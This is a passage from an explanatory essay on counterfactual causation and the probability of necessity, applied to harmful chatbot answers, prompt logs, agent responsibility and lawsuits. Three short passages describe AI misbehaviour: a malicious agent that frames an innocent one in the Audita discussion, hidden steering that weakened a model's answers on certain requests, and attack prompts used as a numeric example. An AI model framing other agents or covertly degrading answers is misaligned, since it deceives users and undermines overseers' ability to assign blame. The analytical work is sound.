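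Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues also prove versions that allow a hidden common cause. One requires an instrumental variable, which influences the outcome only through X and is independent of the outcome's noise. The instrument must strongly influence X and take at least as many values as X. Another requires recorded variables that account for all the dependence between X and the noise. Both versions still assume invertibility, which is a condition on how the noise acts.

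For outcomes with several dimensions, such as images, there is no single ranking to preserve. Imagine the noise as a point from a round cloud. Rotating the cloud leaves its distribution unchanged, so a model can rotate the noise under one condition and not under another without any effect on the data. De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025), in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, propose conditions that exclude such rotations:

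- There is no hidden common cause.
- The noise and the outcomes have continuous distributions, with positive and bounded densities on bounded convex regions.
- The mechanism is an optimal transport map, which turns the noise distribution into the outcome distribution while moving points by the smallest average squared distance.

Only one map satisfies these conditions, and it generalises increasing functions to several dimensions. The paper tests the approach on simulated ellipses, where the noise sets the width and height, the cause is an angle, and the outcome is the point at that angle. The program has to reconstruct the rest of the ellipse from one point. When the noise was independent of the angle, the new method had an average error of 0.76 percent, compared with 607 percent for the earlier method of Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues.

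The researchers knew the true ellipses in this test. They also applied the method to chest X-rays, where nobody knows what a patient's image would have looked like at another age or with another disease. There they could only check the results for consistency, for example by testing whether reversing a change restored the original image. They warn that passing such checks does not establish causal validity. A good fit to the data cannot show that the real process follows the map with the smallest average squared distance.

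### Why a token choice is different

A chatbot's choice of token is not invertible, because every random number in an interval (0.6 to 0.9 for "four" in the sleeping-tablet example) gives the same token.

Describing the noise more coarsely, with one value per token, does not avoid the problem, because the data then refute the assumption of an invertible mechanism with independent noise. Each noise value would have a fixed probability, so changing the instruction could only reassign these probabilities among the tokens. But the token probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 under X=1 and 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 under X=0, and the second set is not a rearrangement of the first. The harm rates also refute the assumption. If the noise had only two values, a harm rate of 10 percent under X=1 would require a rate of 10 or 90 percent under X=0.

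Preserving ranks does not help either, because tokens have no natural order. "Four" comes after "one" as a number, but a vocabulary also contains commas and fragments of words. Harm and no harm can be ordered, and the closest counterpart of an increasing equation for them is monotonicity, the assumption that the instruction never prevents harm. That assumption would single out mix B. For tokens, a developer has to adopt some other coupling, such as the one Gumbel-max sampling provides.

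### Perfect prediction without a coupling

*Counterfactual World Models* proves that these assumptions are necessary however well a model predicts. Suppose a program predicts perfectly and turns noise into outcomes using a separate one-to-one function for each condition. To answer a counterfactual question, we run the function for X=1 backwards to recover the noise, then run the function for X=0 forwards.

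If the noise values are shuffled before they enter the function for X=0, in a way that preserves their overall distribution, the program's predictions stay exactly as good but its counterfactual answers change. Swapping U for −U in the mirrored equations is one such shuffle. The counterfactual answers stay the same only if the same shuffle applies under every condition. *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models* (2023) gives a matching criterion for invertible models learned from data. Their counterfactuals are identifiable if all the models that fit the data recover the same noise, up to a relabelling that does not depend on the cause.

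A language model's weights allow perfect prediction, since they determine the exact probability of every token in every context. But those probabilities do not determine the coupling, as the two samplers for the sleeping-tablet answer showed.

For some physical systems, *Counterfactual World Models* derives an approximate coupling from the laws of motion. If an action and a hidden disturbance act as separate forces, such as a boat's engine and a current, their combined effect over a short time is nearly the sum of their separate effects. In four simulated systems, adding this rule to the same predictive model raised the share of variance that the program explained from 38–46 percent to 86–96 percent. The method can fail where outcomes jump, as they do when a chatbot chooses a token, so there is no comparable physical reason to expect additivity in a chatbot's answers.

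According to Shpitser and Pearl, Dawid argued in 2000 that researchers should not use counterfactuals because nobody can test them directly. Shpitser and Pearl reply that only an analysis of counterfactuals can separate the testable ones from the rest and show what further assumptions the rest require. In their view, a question is not metaphysical if researchers can justify an assumption, such as linearity, that makes it identifiable. This is a good defence of the question about all sessions under X=1. For the question about the customer's own session, researchers would have to justify the assumption with something other than logs and trials.

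*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) accepts this and proposes that analysts estimate the effects of interventions from data and then, as a separate step, openly choose a coupling. It calls this choice "arbitrary and unfalsifiable". That description fits a patient, whose noise nobody can inspect, but it is too strong for software, because the sampler's code determines which token the number 0.72 gives under X=0, even though prompts and answers alone could never reveal it.

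## How probable it is that the harm needed its cause

Prompts and answers may not settle what would have happened in the customer's session, but they do rule out many possibilities. In all three mixes above, the probability that the harm would have been absent under X=0 is at least 0.8. Pearl calls this quantity the probability of necessity:

PN = P(Yₓ₌₀=0 | X=1, Y=1)

It is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. Its counterpart, the probability of sufficiency, concerns sessions that ran under X=0 and ended harmlessly. It is the probability that X=1 would have made such a session harmful:

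PS = P(Yₓ₌₁=1 | X=0, Y=0)

PN and PS can differ greatly. In mix A, PN is 0.9, so a harm that occurred with the instruction present probably needed it. But 98 percent of sessions are harmless under X=0, and only 9 percent of all sessions are harmful only under X=1, so PS is 9/98, or about 0.09. Adding the instruction to a safe session would seldom make it harmful.

The average effect is the difference between the harm rates, 10 − 2 = 8 percentage points. It equals the 9 percent of sessions in which X=1 causes harm minus the 1 percent in which it prevents harm.

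### The but-for test and the balance of probabilities

In law, an event is a but-for cause of an injury if the injury would not have occurred without it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) describes but-for causation as a condition of liability in the current lawsuits over chatbots and suicide. *New bounds for the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (Murtas, Dawid and Musio, 2017) interprets the civil standard of proof, the balance of probabilities, as a probability of necessity (PN) above 50 percent, though this is the interpretation of statisticians, not of a court.

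Liability requires proximate cause as well as but-for cause. *Acting with AI* (2026) discusses this requirement, under which the injury must have been a foreseeable result of the defendant's negligence. The requirement is hard to apply to language models because neither the developer nor the user can predict which false answer a model will give to a new question.

*The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) points out that the but-for question has no precise meaning until somebody specifies what would have replaced the supposed cause. The customer might have received a safe answer if the software had loaded the instruction to refer dose questions to a pharmacist, but a dangerous one if it had loaded no instruction at all. The paper also advises speaking of "a cause" rather than "the cause". If the harm needed both the loaded instruction and the exact wording of the question,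 each has a PN of 1, and the two add up to 2.

A more basic objection is that a probability derived from group rates may not show what happened in one case, even if it is well above one half. *Causality and Association* (2007) compares such evidence to knowing only that a taxi caused an accident and that three in four taxis are blue. The probability that a blue taxi was responsible is 75 percent, but many people would hesitate to hold the company that owns the blue taxis liable on that evidence alone. If courts did so, the company would lose every such case, including those where its rival's taxi caused the accident.

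The pharmacy would be in a similar position. If PN is 0.9 and nothing distinguishes one harmful session from another, the pharmacy is liable for all of them, including the 10% that would have been harmful anyway. If PN is 0.4, it is liable for none, although the instruction caused 40% of them. This is a fair objection to basing an all-or-nothing verdict on group rates, but it does not show that 0.9 is the wrong probability for someone who knows only those rates.

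### Bounds from a randomised trial

Tian and Pearl, in *Probabilities of Causation: Bounds and Identification* (2000), worked out how precisely data can determine PN. If the harm rates under do(X=1) and do(X=0) are p₁ and p₀ instead of 0.10 and 0.02, and a is again the share of sessions that are harmful either way, then the other three shares are p₁ − a, p₀ − a and 1 − p₁ − p₀ + a. If the software picks the instruction at random, PN is 1 − a/p₁.

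No share can be negative. So a cannot exceed p₁ or p₀, and it cannot be less than 0 or less than p₁ + p₀ − 1. The largest and smallest possible values of a give the bounds:

max(0, 1 − p₀/p₁) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − p₀)/p₁)

PN lies between 0.8 and 1 when the harm rates are 10 and 2 percent, and between 0.2 and 1 when they are 10 and 8 percent. These bounds are sharp, meaning no method can narrow them without more data or assumptions. For rates of 10 and 2 percent, mix B reaches the lower bound and mix C reaches the upper one.

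The lower bound exceeds one half when p₁ is more than twice p₀. Epidemiologists call the ratio p₁/p₀ the relative risk, and courts have often treated a relative risk above 2 as a criterion of legal responsibility. Tian and Pearl describe this as a conservative reading of "more probable than not", since the true PN may be higher than the lower bound. But a relative risk below 2 does not show that the cause was probably unnecessary. With rates of 10 and 8 percent, the instruction might have been necessary for anywhere from a fifth to all of the harmful answers. Dawid and colleagues sympathize with a judge who must decide on the balance of probabilities when the evidence shows only that the probability lies between 0.4 and 0.8.

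The upper bound on PN falls below 1 only when the harm rates with and without the instruction add up to more than 100 percent. A trial therefore cannot rule out that every harmful answer needed the instruction if the harm is rare, but it can if the harm is common. Suppose a set of attack prompts produces harmful answers 90 percent of the time with a certain phrase and 80 percent without it. PN is then between 0.11 and 0.22, so any given harmful answer produced with the phrase would probably have been harmful without it.

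All these figures treat the measured rates as exact. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) points out that in a real study, the bounds also have statistical uncertainty.

### Combining the trial with logs

If the software did not pick the instruction at random, the sessions under X=1 may differ from the rest, and the bounds above may be wrong. Tian and Pearl's general bounds combine a trial with ordinary logs:

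- Lower bound: [P(Y=1) − P(Y=1 | do(X=0))] / P(X=1, Y=1), or 0 if that is negative
- Upper bound: [P(Y=0 | do(X=0)) − P(X=0, Y=0)] / P(X=1, Y=1), or 1 if that is greater than 1

The terms with "do" come from the trial and the others from the logs. In the lower bound, the sessions that ran under X=0 cancel out, leaving the net number of harmful answers that X=0 would have avoided in the sessions under X=1. In the earlier example this was about 78 out of 120, so PN is at least 0.65.

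Tian and Pearl use an invented lawsuit to show how much combining trial and observational data can add. In the lawsuit, a Mr A died after choosing to take a drug. In a trial, 16 of every 1,000 people died with the drug and 14 without it, so the trial alone only places PN between 0.125 and 1. Among people who chose for themselves, half took the drug, and 2 of every 1,000 users died, compared with 28 of every 1,000 non-users. Combining the two sets of data raises the lower bound to (0.015 − 0.014)/0.001 = 1, so Mr A would certainly have survived without the drug.

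The trial shows that 14 in every 1,000 people would die without the drug. Non-users who died make up 14 in every 1,000 of the whole population, so none of the users would have died without it. But this result is fragile. If the trial had found 14.5 deaths per 1,000 without the drug, the lower bound would have dropped to one half.

Recording the steps between cause and outcome can also narrow the bounds on PN. In an aspirin example from Dawid and colleagues, 30 percent of patients recover with treatment and 12 percent without, so PN is between 0.6 and 1. Suppose the treatment works only through one measurable step, and a quarter of the treated patients who recover do so without that step. The treatment can hardly have caused those recoveries, so the upper bound falls to 0.76, while the lower bound stays at 0.6. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) also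 tightens bounds, for cases where analysts know only part of the graph. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) derives formulas for causes and outcomes with more than two values, such as several instructions or several grades of harm.

### When monotonicity is credible

Monotonicity, the assumption that the cause never prevents the outcome in any single case, rules out sessions that are harmful only with X=0. The share p₀ − a is then zero, a equals p₀, and with a randomised instruction PN has a single value:

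PN = 1 − p₀/p₁

This is the lower bound, so PN is 0.8 for harm rates of 10 and 2 percent and 0.2 for rates of 10 and 8 percent. PN is lowest when the instruction never prevents harm, because the trial fixes the net effect, and each session in which the instruction prevents harm must therefore be offset by another in which it causes harm. With rates of 10 and 8 percent, a defendant has good reason to assume monotonicity, since it puts PN well below one half.

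Data can refute monotonicity, most simply by showing more harm under X=0 than under X=1. Tian and Pearl add a test that uses logs. If monotonicity holds, the overall harm rate in the logs must lie between the two harm rates in the trial. Passing these tests does not confirm monotonicity, since nobody observes the same session under both instructions.

Splitting the cases into groups can also refute monotonicity. In a second example from Dawid and colleagues, the outcome occurs in 36 percent of cases with the cause and 18 percent without it, so monotonicity would give a PN of 0.5. But the cases consist of two groups of equal size. The cause raises the rate from 12 to 60 percent in one group and lowers it from 24 to 12 percent in the other, so monotonicity is false. Even for a case whose group is unknown, taking the groups into account raises the lower bound on PN to 0.67, which rules out the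 value of 0.5.

An instruction could easily have such mixed effects. Telling the chatbot to be brief and leave out warnings might cause a dangerous answer when a customer asks for a number. It might also prevent one when a longer answer would have included a mistake about doses. A phrase like "I am a nurse" could make some answers recklessly frank and others more careful and technical.

Monotonicity is much more credible when the software allows an effect in only one direction. Suppose a filter replaces harmful drafts with a fixed refusal and has no influence on the drafts themselves, and X=1 means the chain switched it off. Switching it off can then never prevent harm. Changing an instruction offers no such guarantee, because it changes the probabilities of all the tokens.

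Even an instruction that always makes the harmful token more likely can violate monotonicity. In the sleeping-tablet example, X=1 raises the probability of "four" from 0.1 to 0.3, which puts PN for that token between 0.67 and 1. With the first of the two samplers described earlier, the random numbers from 0.5 to 0.6 give "four" only under X=0, so monotonicity fails and PN is 1. With the sampler that puts "four" first, monotonicity holds and PN is 0.67.

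*Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* treats monotonicity as an option that an analyst can select, at a cost, alongside real experiments to narrow the bounds. For wording in a prompt, that cost should be high.

### Two instructions that are each enough

The but-for test can fail even if we know everything about a session. Suppose the chatbot received two instructions at once, one to leave out warnings and one never to refuse a question. Given this customer's question and this session's noise, either instruction alone would have produced the dangerous answer, and with neither the answer would have been harmless. The harm plainly came from the instructions, but removing only one of them would not have prevented it. PN is therefore 0 for each instruction, and neither is a but-for cause.

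Halpern and Pearl developed a definition of actual causation, meaning the causation of one particular event, that covers such cases. It has three versions, and Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, presents the simplest. Given a model and the values of its noise terms, a set of events is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The events and the outcome all occurred.
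2. If the events had been different, the outcome would not have occurred, provided that we hold some other variables (possibly none) at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of the set meets conditions 1 and 2.

The warnings instruction alone fails condition 2, because removing it leaves the answer harmful whether or not we hold the refusal instruction in place. The two instructions together pass, since removing both makes the answer harmless, and condition 3 holds because neither passes alone. So the pair is the cause, and each instruction is part of it. Halpern suggests that a "part of a cause" is often what people mean by a cause in ordinary speech. Under his two earlier versions with Pearl, each instruction is a cause in its own right, because we can also imagine the other instruction absent.

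Holding variables fixed matters most when one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later, so Suzy's throw is not a but-for cause. However, Billy's rock never hit the bottle, and if we hold that fact fixed, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw. Her throw is therefore a cause and Billy's is not. Similarly, a program might take a wrong dose from the first document it finds and never open a second one with the same error.

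### Costs and rivals of the definition

Whether an event counts as a cause depends on which variables the model contains. Halpern shows this with a forest fire where lightning struck and an arsonist dropped a match, and either alone would have started the fire. In a model with variables for the lightning, the match and the fire, the lightning and the match are each part of the cause. If we add a variable for "match but no lightning" and let the fire depend on that variable and the lightning, the lightning becomes the only cause, even though the fire still occurs under the same combinations of lightning and match.

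Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, regard this dependence as a virtue, because it moves the argument to which causal model represents the situation better. People can usually agree on that for rocks or documents. Agreement is harder for two instructions in one context, because the network processes them together and has no obvious variable that records which one caused the output. A company could choose a causal model in which the instruction it wrote does not count as a cause.

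The definition also requires a known model with known noise, which is much more information than the harm rates that Tian and Pearl's bounds on PN need. Applying it takes a lot of computation, because condition 2 may require searching through many sets of variables to hold fixed. Halpern proves that checking even a single event is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every large model.

Rival definitions of cause differ on some cases. Under Hitchcock's, something is a cause if the outcome depends on it along one causal path when everything off that path is held fixed. Halpern objects that this misses a cause that acts along two paths when either path alone is enough to produce the outcome. For example, if an instruction led to harm both directly and through the documents it made the chatbot retrieve, and either path was enough, Hitchcock's definition would not count the instruction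 as a cause, even though the harm would not have happened without it.

Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, starts from the legal NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. The warnings instruction was enough for the harm, and the other conditions in the set would not have been enough without it, so it counts as a cause. The refusal instruction counts as a cause for the same reason. Beckers formalises the test in twelve ways and shows that one is equivalent to Halpern's 2015 definition, but prefers another that handles the standard examples better. He doubts that examples alone can settle which definition is right, because there are too many and people's intuitions about them differ.

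In one of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant in a river, company B dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. Only A is a cause under the 2015 definition, but the law would typically treat B as a contributor too. Halpern suggests handling such cases with degrees of responsibility and blame.

### Responsibility for harm by AI systems

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) applies the 2015 definition to groups of AI agents that send each other commands. The system keeps a signed record of every command and first discards those whose effects never reached the harmful outcome. It then searches for the smallest sets of commands that meet Halpern's conditions, and reruns the incident without them to confirm the result. An agent's degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the sum of the number of commands in the cause and the number of variables held fixed. Two commands that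 are each enough for the harm therefore get one half each. The degrees need not add up to 1.

For teams of language models solving school mathematics problems, the method's error in assigning responsibility was about a third of that of a language model acting as judge. Du and Chen also prove that the method agrees with the NESS test when adding a command never prevents harm, as in all their test scenarios. This condition is less certain to hold for language models reading each other's messages, for the same reasons that monotonicity is doubtful for prompts.

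Du and Chen also describe an attack that exposes a limit of causal definitions in general. If a certain innocent agent has sent a message, a malicious agent cites it and issues a harmful command. Otherwise, the malicious agent behaves well. The innocent message is then a but-for cause of the harm, with a degree of responsibility of 1. Du and Chen therefore hold an agent culpable only if it also broke a duty that was on record before the incident. A customer's harmless turn of phrase can likewise be a but-for cause of a dangerous answer.

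Exact calculation takes so much computation that other researchers use simpler methods. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) approximates degrees of responsibility by random sampling. Aryan, Chockler and Mousavi, in *Causal Liability in Autonomous Systems*, divide liability among the suppliers of a machine such as a self-driving car. They return to the but-for test but apply it to sets of components, looking for the smallest set whose replacement with correctly working versions would have prevented the failure. When two faults would each have been enough to cause the failure, this method identifies both. It requires a specification of what each part should have done, which exists for a braking sensor but usually not for a chatbot's answer to an open question.

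Some accounts assign responsibility without a but-for cause. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, consider an AI that makes decisions and can flag difficult cases for a human. They measure overall blame for using the AI by how much, on average, it raises the probability of a bad outcome compared with a human working alone. For a single bad outcome, they ask whether the human would have made the same mistake. If so, and the AI did not flag the case, they still hold the AI and the designer of the flagging mechanism responsible, because a trustworthy system should have asked for help.

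Ordinary people's judgements also depart from the but-for test. Carro and Lagnado told participants about a user and an AI whose joint actions led to the hacking of bank accounts. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, participants rated the AI as the stronger cause, at about 80 to 42 on a 100-point scale. When the user ordered the hacking, they rated the user higher, at 82 to 62, even though they thought the harm was about as likely to have happened without the user as without the AI. When another experiment included the AI's developer, participants saw the developer as a strong cause too, and this lowered their ratings of the user but not of the AI.

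## Hidden common causes in logs of prompts and outputs

The pharmacy could pick its instruction at random, but nobody randomly assigns what users type. A phrase may therefore be correlated with harm in a log even if it has no effect on the harm rate.

In an invented health-information service, the software retrieves a leaflet for hospital staff in half of all sessions. It shows the leaflet beside the chat window and adds it to the chatbot's context, but does not log it. The leaflet contains the phrase "maximum tolerated dose". Of the users who see it, 80 percent type the phrase themselves, against 20 percent of the others. The leaflet also lists hospital doses, which the chatbot sometimes passes on as advice. Harm therefore follows in 10 percent of sessions with the leaflet and 1 percent of sessions without it, and the phrase changes neither rate. In 1,000 sessions, the harmful answers divide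 as follows:

| | With the phrase | Without the phrase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaflet retrieved | 40 of 400 (10%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| No leaflet | 1 of 100 (1%) | 4 of 400 (1%) |
| All sessions, as logged | 41 of 500 (8.2%) | 14 of 500 (2.8%) |

The service's safety team sees only the last row. If it assumes monotonicity and overlooks a possible hidden common cause, it calculates a probability of necessity (PN) of 1 − 2.8/8.2, or 0.66. It would conclude that a harmful answer probably would not have occurred without the user's wording, although deleting the phrase from every session would not change the harm rate.

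### Correcting the calculation with a trial

The team can test the phrase by having the software delete it from a random sample of sessions before the chatbot reads them. Harm then occurs in 5.5 percent of the sample, the same as the overall rate in the log. Tian and Pearl show how to combine the two sources under monotonicity. With X=1 for sessions that contain the phrase:

PN = [1 − P(Y=1 | X=0) / P(Y=1 | X=1)] + [P(Y=1 | X=0) − P(Y=1 | do(X=0))] / P(X=1, Y=1)

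The first bracket is the naive estimate of 0.66. The second term corrects for the hidden common cause and is (0.028 − 0.055)/0.041 = −0.66, so the corrected probability of necessity (PN) is 0.

The correction can be large even when the bias in the harm rate is small, because the formula divides that bias by the share of sessions with both the phrase and the harm. A bias of 2.7 percentage points produced the false 0.66. In the lawsuit over Mr A's drug, the bias was 1.4 points in the other direction. The first term in that case is −13 and the correction is +14, which gives the PN of 1.

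Without monotonicity, the general bounds from the previous section apply. The lower bound is (0.055 − 0.055)/0.041 = 0. The formula for the upper bound gives 11.2, which is above 1, so PN may lie anywhere from 0 to 1. Tian and Pearl show that when a hidden common cause is possible, neither the log alone nor the trial alone restricts PN, even under monotonicity.

### Logging the leaflet

Suppose the service starts to log the leaflet, so the common cause is no longer hidden. The team can then compare sessions within each row of the table, and the association disappears: 10 percent against 10 percent, and 1 percent against 1 percent.

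Yet the bounds on the probability that the phrase was necessary for the harm in a single session are still 0 and 1. As in the coin-guessing game, equal rates of harm with and without the phrase are consistent both with the phrase never mattering and with every harmful answer given with the phrase depending on it. The team has no further common cause to log, but it still doesn't know the coupling, which is how the answers with and without the phrase are jointly distributed.

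Recording more variables can narrow the bounds if the cause works differently in different groups, as in Dawid and colleagues' two-group example. In a similar example from *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025), a recorded variable raises the lower bound on PN from 0 to 0.6. Recording the leaflet does not raise the lower bound because the phrase makes no difference to the rate in either group.

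### Why a complete context is enough

Users differ in many ways that no log records, including what they intend to do with the answer. These differences affect the answer only through what reaches the model. If a nurse and a teenager send the same model identical contexts, it computes the same probabilities for both, apart from small numerical differences.

In the graph, the user's intentions affect the answer only through the context. Once the team holds the whole context fixed, the intentions provide no further information about the answer. If the context is complete, the team can therefore control for all common causes without knowing what they are. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) explicitly assumes that the recorded context includes every input that affected the model when it answered.

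Such a record is hard to use by counting, however, because long contexts are rarely alike. The team will not find a second session that matches the first in everything except the phrase, so it has to find a few variables that capture the common causes, as the leaflet does here, or run the model again.

### What makes a context incomplete

The information these logs most commonly omit is what the model draws from memory and retrieval. A chatbot with memory may read notes from a conversation last month. If those notes mention that the user works in a hospital, the chatbot may answer more frankly. The user's job also affects how they phrase questions, so it influences both the prompt and the output, but a log of today's messages would not show this.

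Hidden instructions can come from the provider as well as from the company that runs the chatbot. The system card (a developer's report on a new model) for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, quoted in Willison (2026), announced safeguards, invisible to users, that would make the model less effective at requests about developing frontier language models. The methods included rewriting the prompt, steering vectors (numbers added to the network's internal activity) and small adjustments to the weights. Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company reversed the policy within 48 hours and replaced it with a visible switch to another model. Steering vectors and changed weights are not text, so even a complete record of the text the model read would not have revealed them.

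Routing decides which model version answers. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that automatic checks review everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results. A request can therefore go to a less capable model because of content the user did not type. If an unlogged file triggers the switch and also influences the user's wording, it is a hidden common cause of the model version and the prompt. Anthropic's apps label the answer with the model that gave it, so at least the version can be observed.

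The team should use that label carefully. If the phrase itself triggers the switch, the change of model is part of the phrase's effect, and comparing only sessions answered by the same model would leave that part out.

InfoQ (2025) reports that a routing error at Anthropic affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on August 31, 2025. A fault that occurs regardless of the prompt only adds noise. But if a company had introduced a new prompt that same week, its log would have mixed the effects of the prompt and the fault.

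An output filter acts after the model has finished, and it may use information that the model never saw. Anthropic says it is factoring "account trust signals" into its checks. A user's history could then influence both how they word a question and whether the answer gets through, without appearing in the context. The argument from completeness holds only if the record covers the inputs of every program that shapes the final answer.

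### When the log keeps only some sessions

Selection, or which sessions enter the log, is a separate problem that can mislead even if the record of each session is complete. Suppose the health service keeps only sessions that led to a complaint, and that every harmful answer leads to one. It then keeps 55 of every 1,000 sessions, and 41 of those 55 (75 percent) contain the phrase. This figure alone does not show that the phrase is associated with harm, because 75 percent of the harmless sessions might contain it too.

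Epidemiologists face this problem in case-control studies, which recruit people with a disease and compare them with people who do not have it. Sui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Causal Attribution under Case-Control Sampling*, work out what such data reveal about PN. They need a sample of harmless sessions and, from some other source, the overall harm rate. Under monotonicity these give PN exactly, and without it they give a lower bound. If harm is rare, an approximation works without the overall rate, with an error that shrinks in proportion to that rate. When nothing else is on record, the approximation compares the odds of the phrase in harmless and harmful sessions:

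PN ≈ 1 − (459/486) / (41/14) = 0.68

This is close to the 0.66 from the full log, and both are wrong because the log omits the leaflet, which is a common cause. Sui and colleagues assume that the data include all common causes. If the leaflet had been logged, their method would give 0.

They also assume that selection depends only on the outcome, which is doubtful for complaints. Suppose a phrase appears in half of all sessions and has no connection with harm, but people who use it are twice as likely to complain about a harmful answer. Two thirds of the complaints would contain the phrase, and the approximation would give a PN of 0.5.

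### Remedies and their assumptions

Adjustment means calculating the harm rate at each value of a common cause and then averaging the rates. For sessions without the phrase, this gives 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5%, which matches the trial. Sun and Zhang (2026) state the main conditions in *Nonparametric Identification and Inference for Counterfactual Distributions with Confounding*. The logs must record every common cause, and sessions with and without the phrase must both occur at every value of those causes.

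The common cause may also be hard to measure. *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that hard tasks lower a model's scores and also lead people to write more complex prompts. A naive reader of the log might infer that complex prompts cause poor answers. The difficulty of a task is present in the text of the question, but an analyst has to quantify it before adjusting for it.

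A randomised rollout gives a new instruction or model version to sessions chosen by chance, so no common cause, recorded or not, can influence the choice. Its result carries over to other sessions only if they resemble those in the trial. Trials are also expensive and may leave wide bounds. In a worked example from *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification*, the log alone shows only that the share of cases in which the outcome occurs with the cause but not without it is between 0 and 60 percent. Testing one of the two conditions guarantees a range no wider than 50 points, and testing both guarantees a range no wider than 40.

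Ordinary logs can make a small trial more precise. Jin and Syrgkanis simulated logs and trials from real model outputs and used them to choose a model to summarise each news article. They measured how far the chosen model fell short of the best one, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 20 randomised outcomes, the average shortfall was 0.0170 using the trial alone and 0.0128 after pooling it with 2,000 logged outcomes. With 200 randomised outcomes, the trial alone did slightly better, with a shortfall of 0.0121 compared with 0.0128 for the pooled data.

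If the team can't control the cause, it may have an instrument, something that shifts the cause and affects the outcome only through that shift. The health service could show half its users, chosen at random, a sample question that contains the phrase. If this raised use of the phrase from 50 to 70 percent and harm stayed at 5.5 percent, the phrase would have no average effect on the users who adopted it because of the sample question. The conclusion fails if the sample question also changes what people ask about.

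Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, suggest that a system instruction to be friendlier could serve as an instrument for how friendly answers are. This seems risky because the instruction would probably also change how long and how cautious the answers are.

Sensitivity bounds replace the claim that no hidden common cause exists with a limit on its strength. Suppose the team assumes that no hidden circumstance is more than twice as common in sessions with the phrase as in sessions without it. Sessions with the phrase would then have had a harm rate of at most 2 × 2.8 = 5.6 percent if the phrase had been absent. Their actual rate was 8.2 percent, so PN is at least 2.6/8.2, or 0.32. But the leaflet is four times as common in sessions with the phrase, and with a limit of four, the lower bound falls to 0. The result therefore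 depends on a limit that the team cannot determine from the log.

### Running the model again

With a chatbot, the team can also address hidden common causes in a way that medicine can't, by changing the phrase in the saved context and running the model many times with fresh sampling noise. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) used this approach to study how politeness affects the length of answers. It classified prompts as polite or not, rewrote each into the opposite form, and sent both forms to GPT-4-Turbo. People who write politely may ask about different things, but this cannot distort a comparison between two forms of the same request.

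Resampling requires the complete context and an unchanged model. Athey and colleagues note that providers keep many, but not all, old versions of their language models available for a time.

The edit also has to be well defined, because there are many ways to remove a phrase from a question or make a request polite, and they may have different effects. *Compared to What?* (2026) describes three responses: specifying the new wording exactly, showing that the effect is stable across several wordings, or estimating an average over them. It also recommends checking whether the effect is larger than that of a harmless rewording. If any small edit changes the answer as often as deleting "maximum tolerated dose" does, the phrase's meaning probably doesn't explain the change.

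In a context with the leaflet, resampling might show harm in 10 percent of runs both with and without the phrase, in which case PN for the original session could be anywhere from 0 to 1. In another context the rates might be 97 percent with the phrase and 1 percent without it, which would put the lower bound on PN at 0.99. Resampling with fresh noise can therefore support a firm conclusion about one session, but only when removing the phrase changes the rate of harm enough.

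### From a harmful answer to an injury

Courts are mostly concerned with what happened to a person after the answer. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) discusses eight complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs. *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Focal News, 2026) reports that the company faces 33 coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco. *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes the parents' allegation, which no court has tested, that their daughter reduced her medication to nothing with the chatbot's help and that this contributed to her death.

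Such a claim involves a longer chain:

prompt → answer → the person's decision → injury

Even a developer with the model and the complete context can rerun only the first step. The second can't be repeated because a person who has read one answer cannot return to the state of mind in which they read it and receive a different one. If the person has died, nobody can ask them how a different answer would have affected them.

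A user's intention can be a hidden common cause of the prompt and the injury. Someone who already wants to stop taking a drug is more likely to ask a chatbot how to do it, and more likely to stop whatever the chatbot answers. Accounting for the complete context blocks the path from this intention to the answer, but the intention can still lead to the injury by a path outside the software. Jin and Syrgkanis's causal model has the same structure. A reader who likes concise prose may choose a model known for it and then rate its summaries highly. Running a different model on the same article shows what it would have written, but not how that reader would have rated it. Jin and Syrgkanis's method therefore needs a randomised experiment for the ratings as well as reruns for the text.

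This difficulty arises in long conversations before any injury occurs. If the chatbot's first answer had been different, the user would probably have typed a different second message, and no record of that message exists. Jin and Syrgkanis limit their result to single exchanges for this reason.

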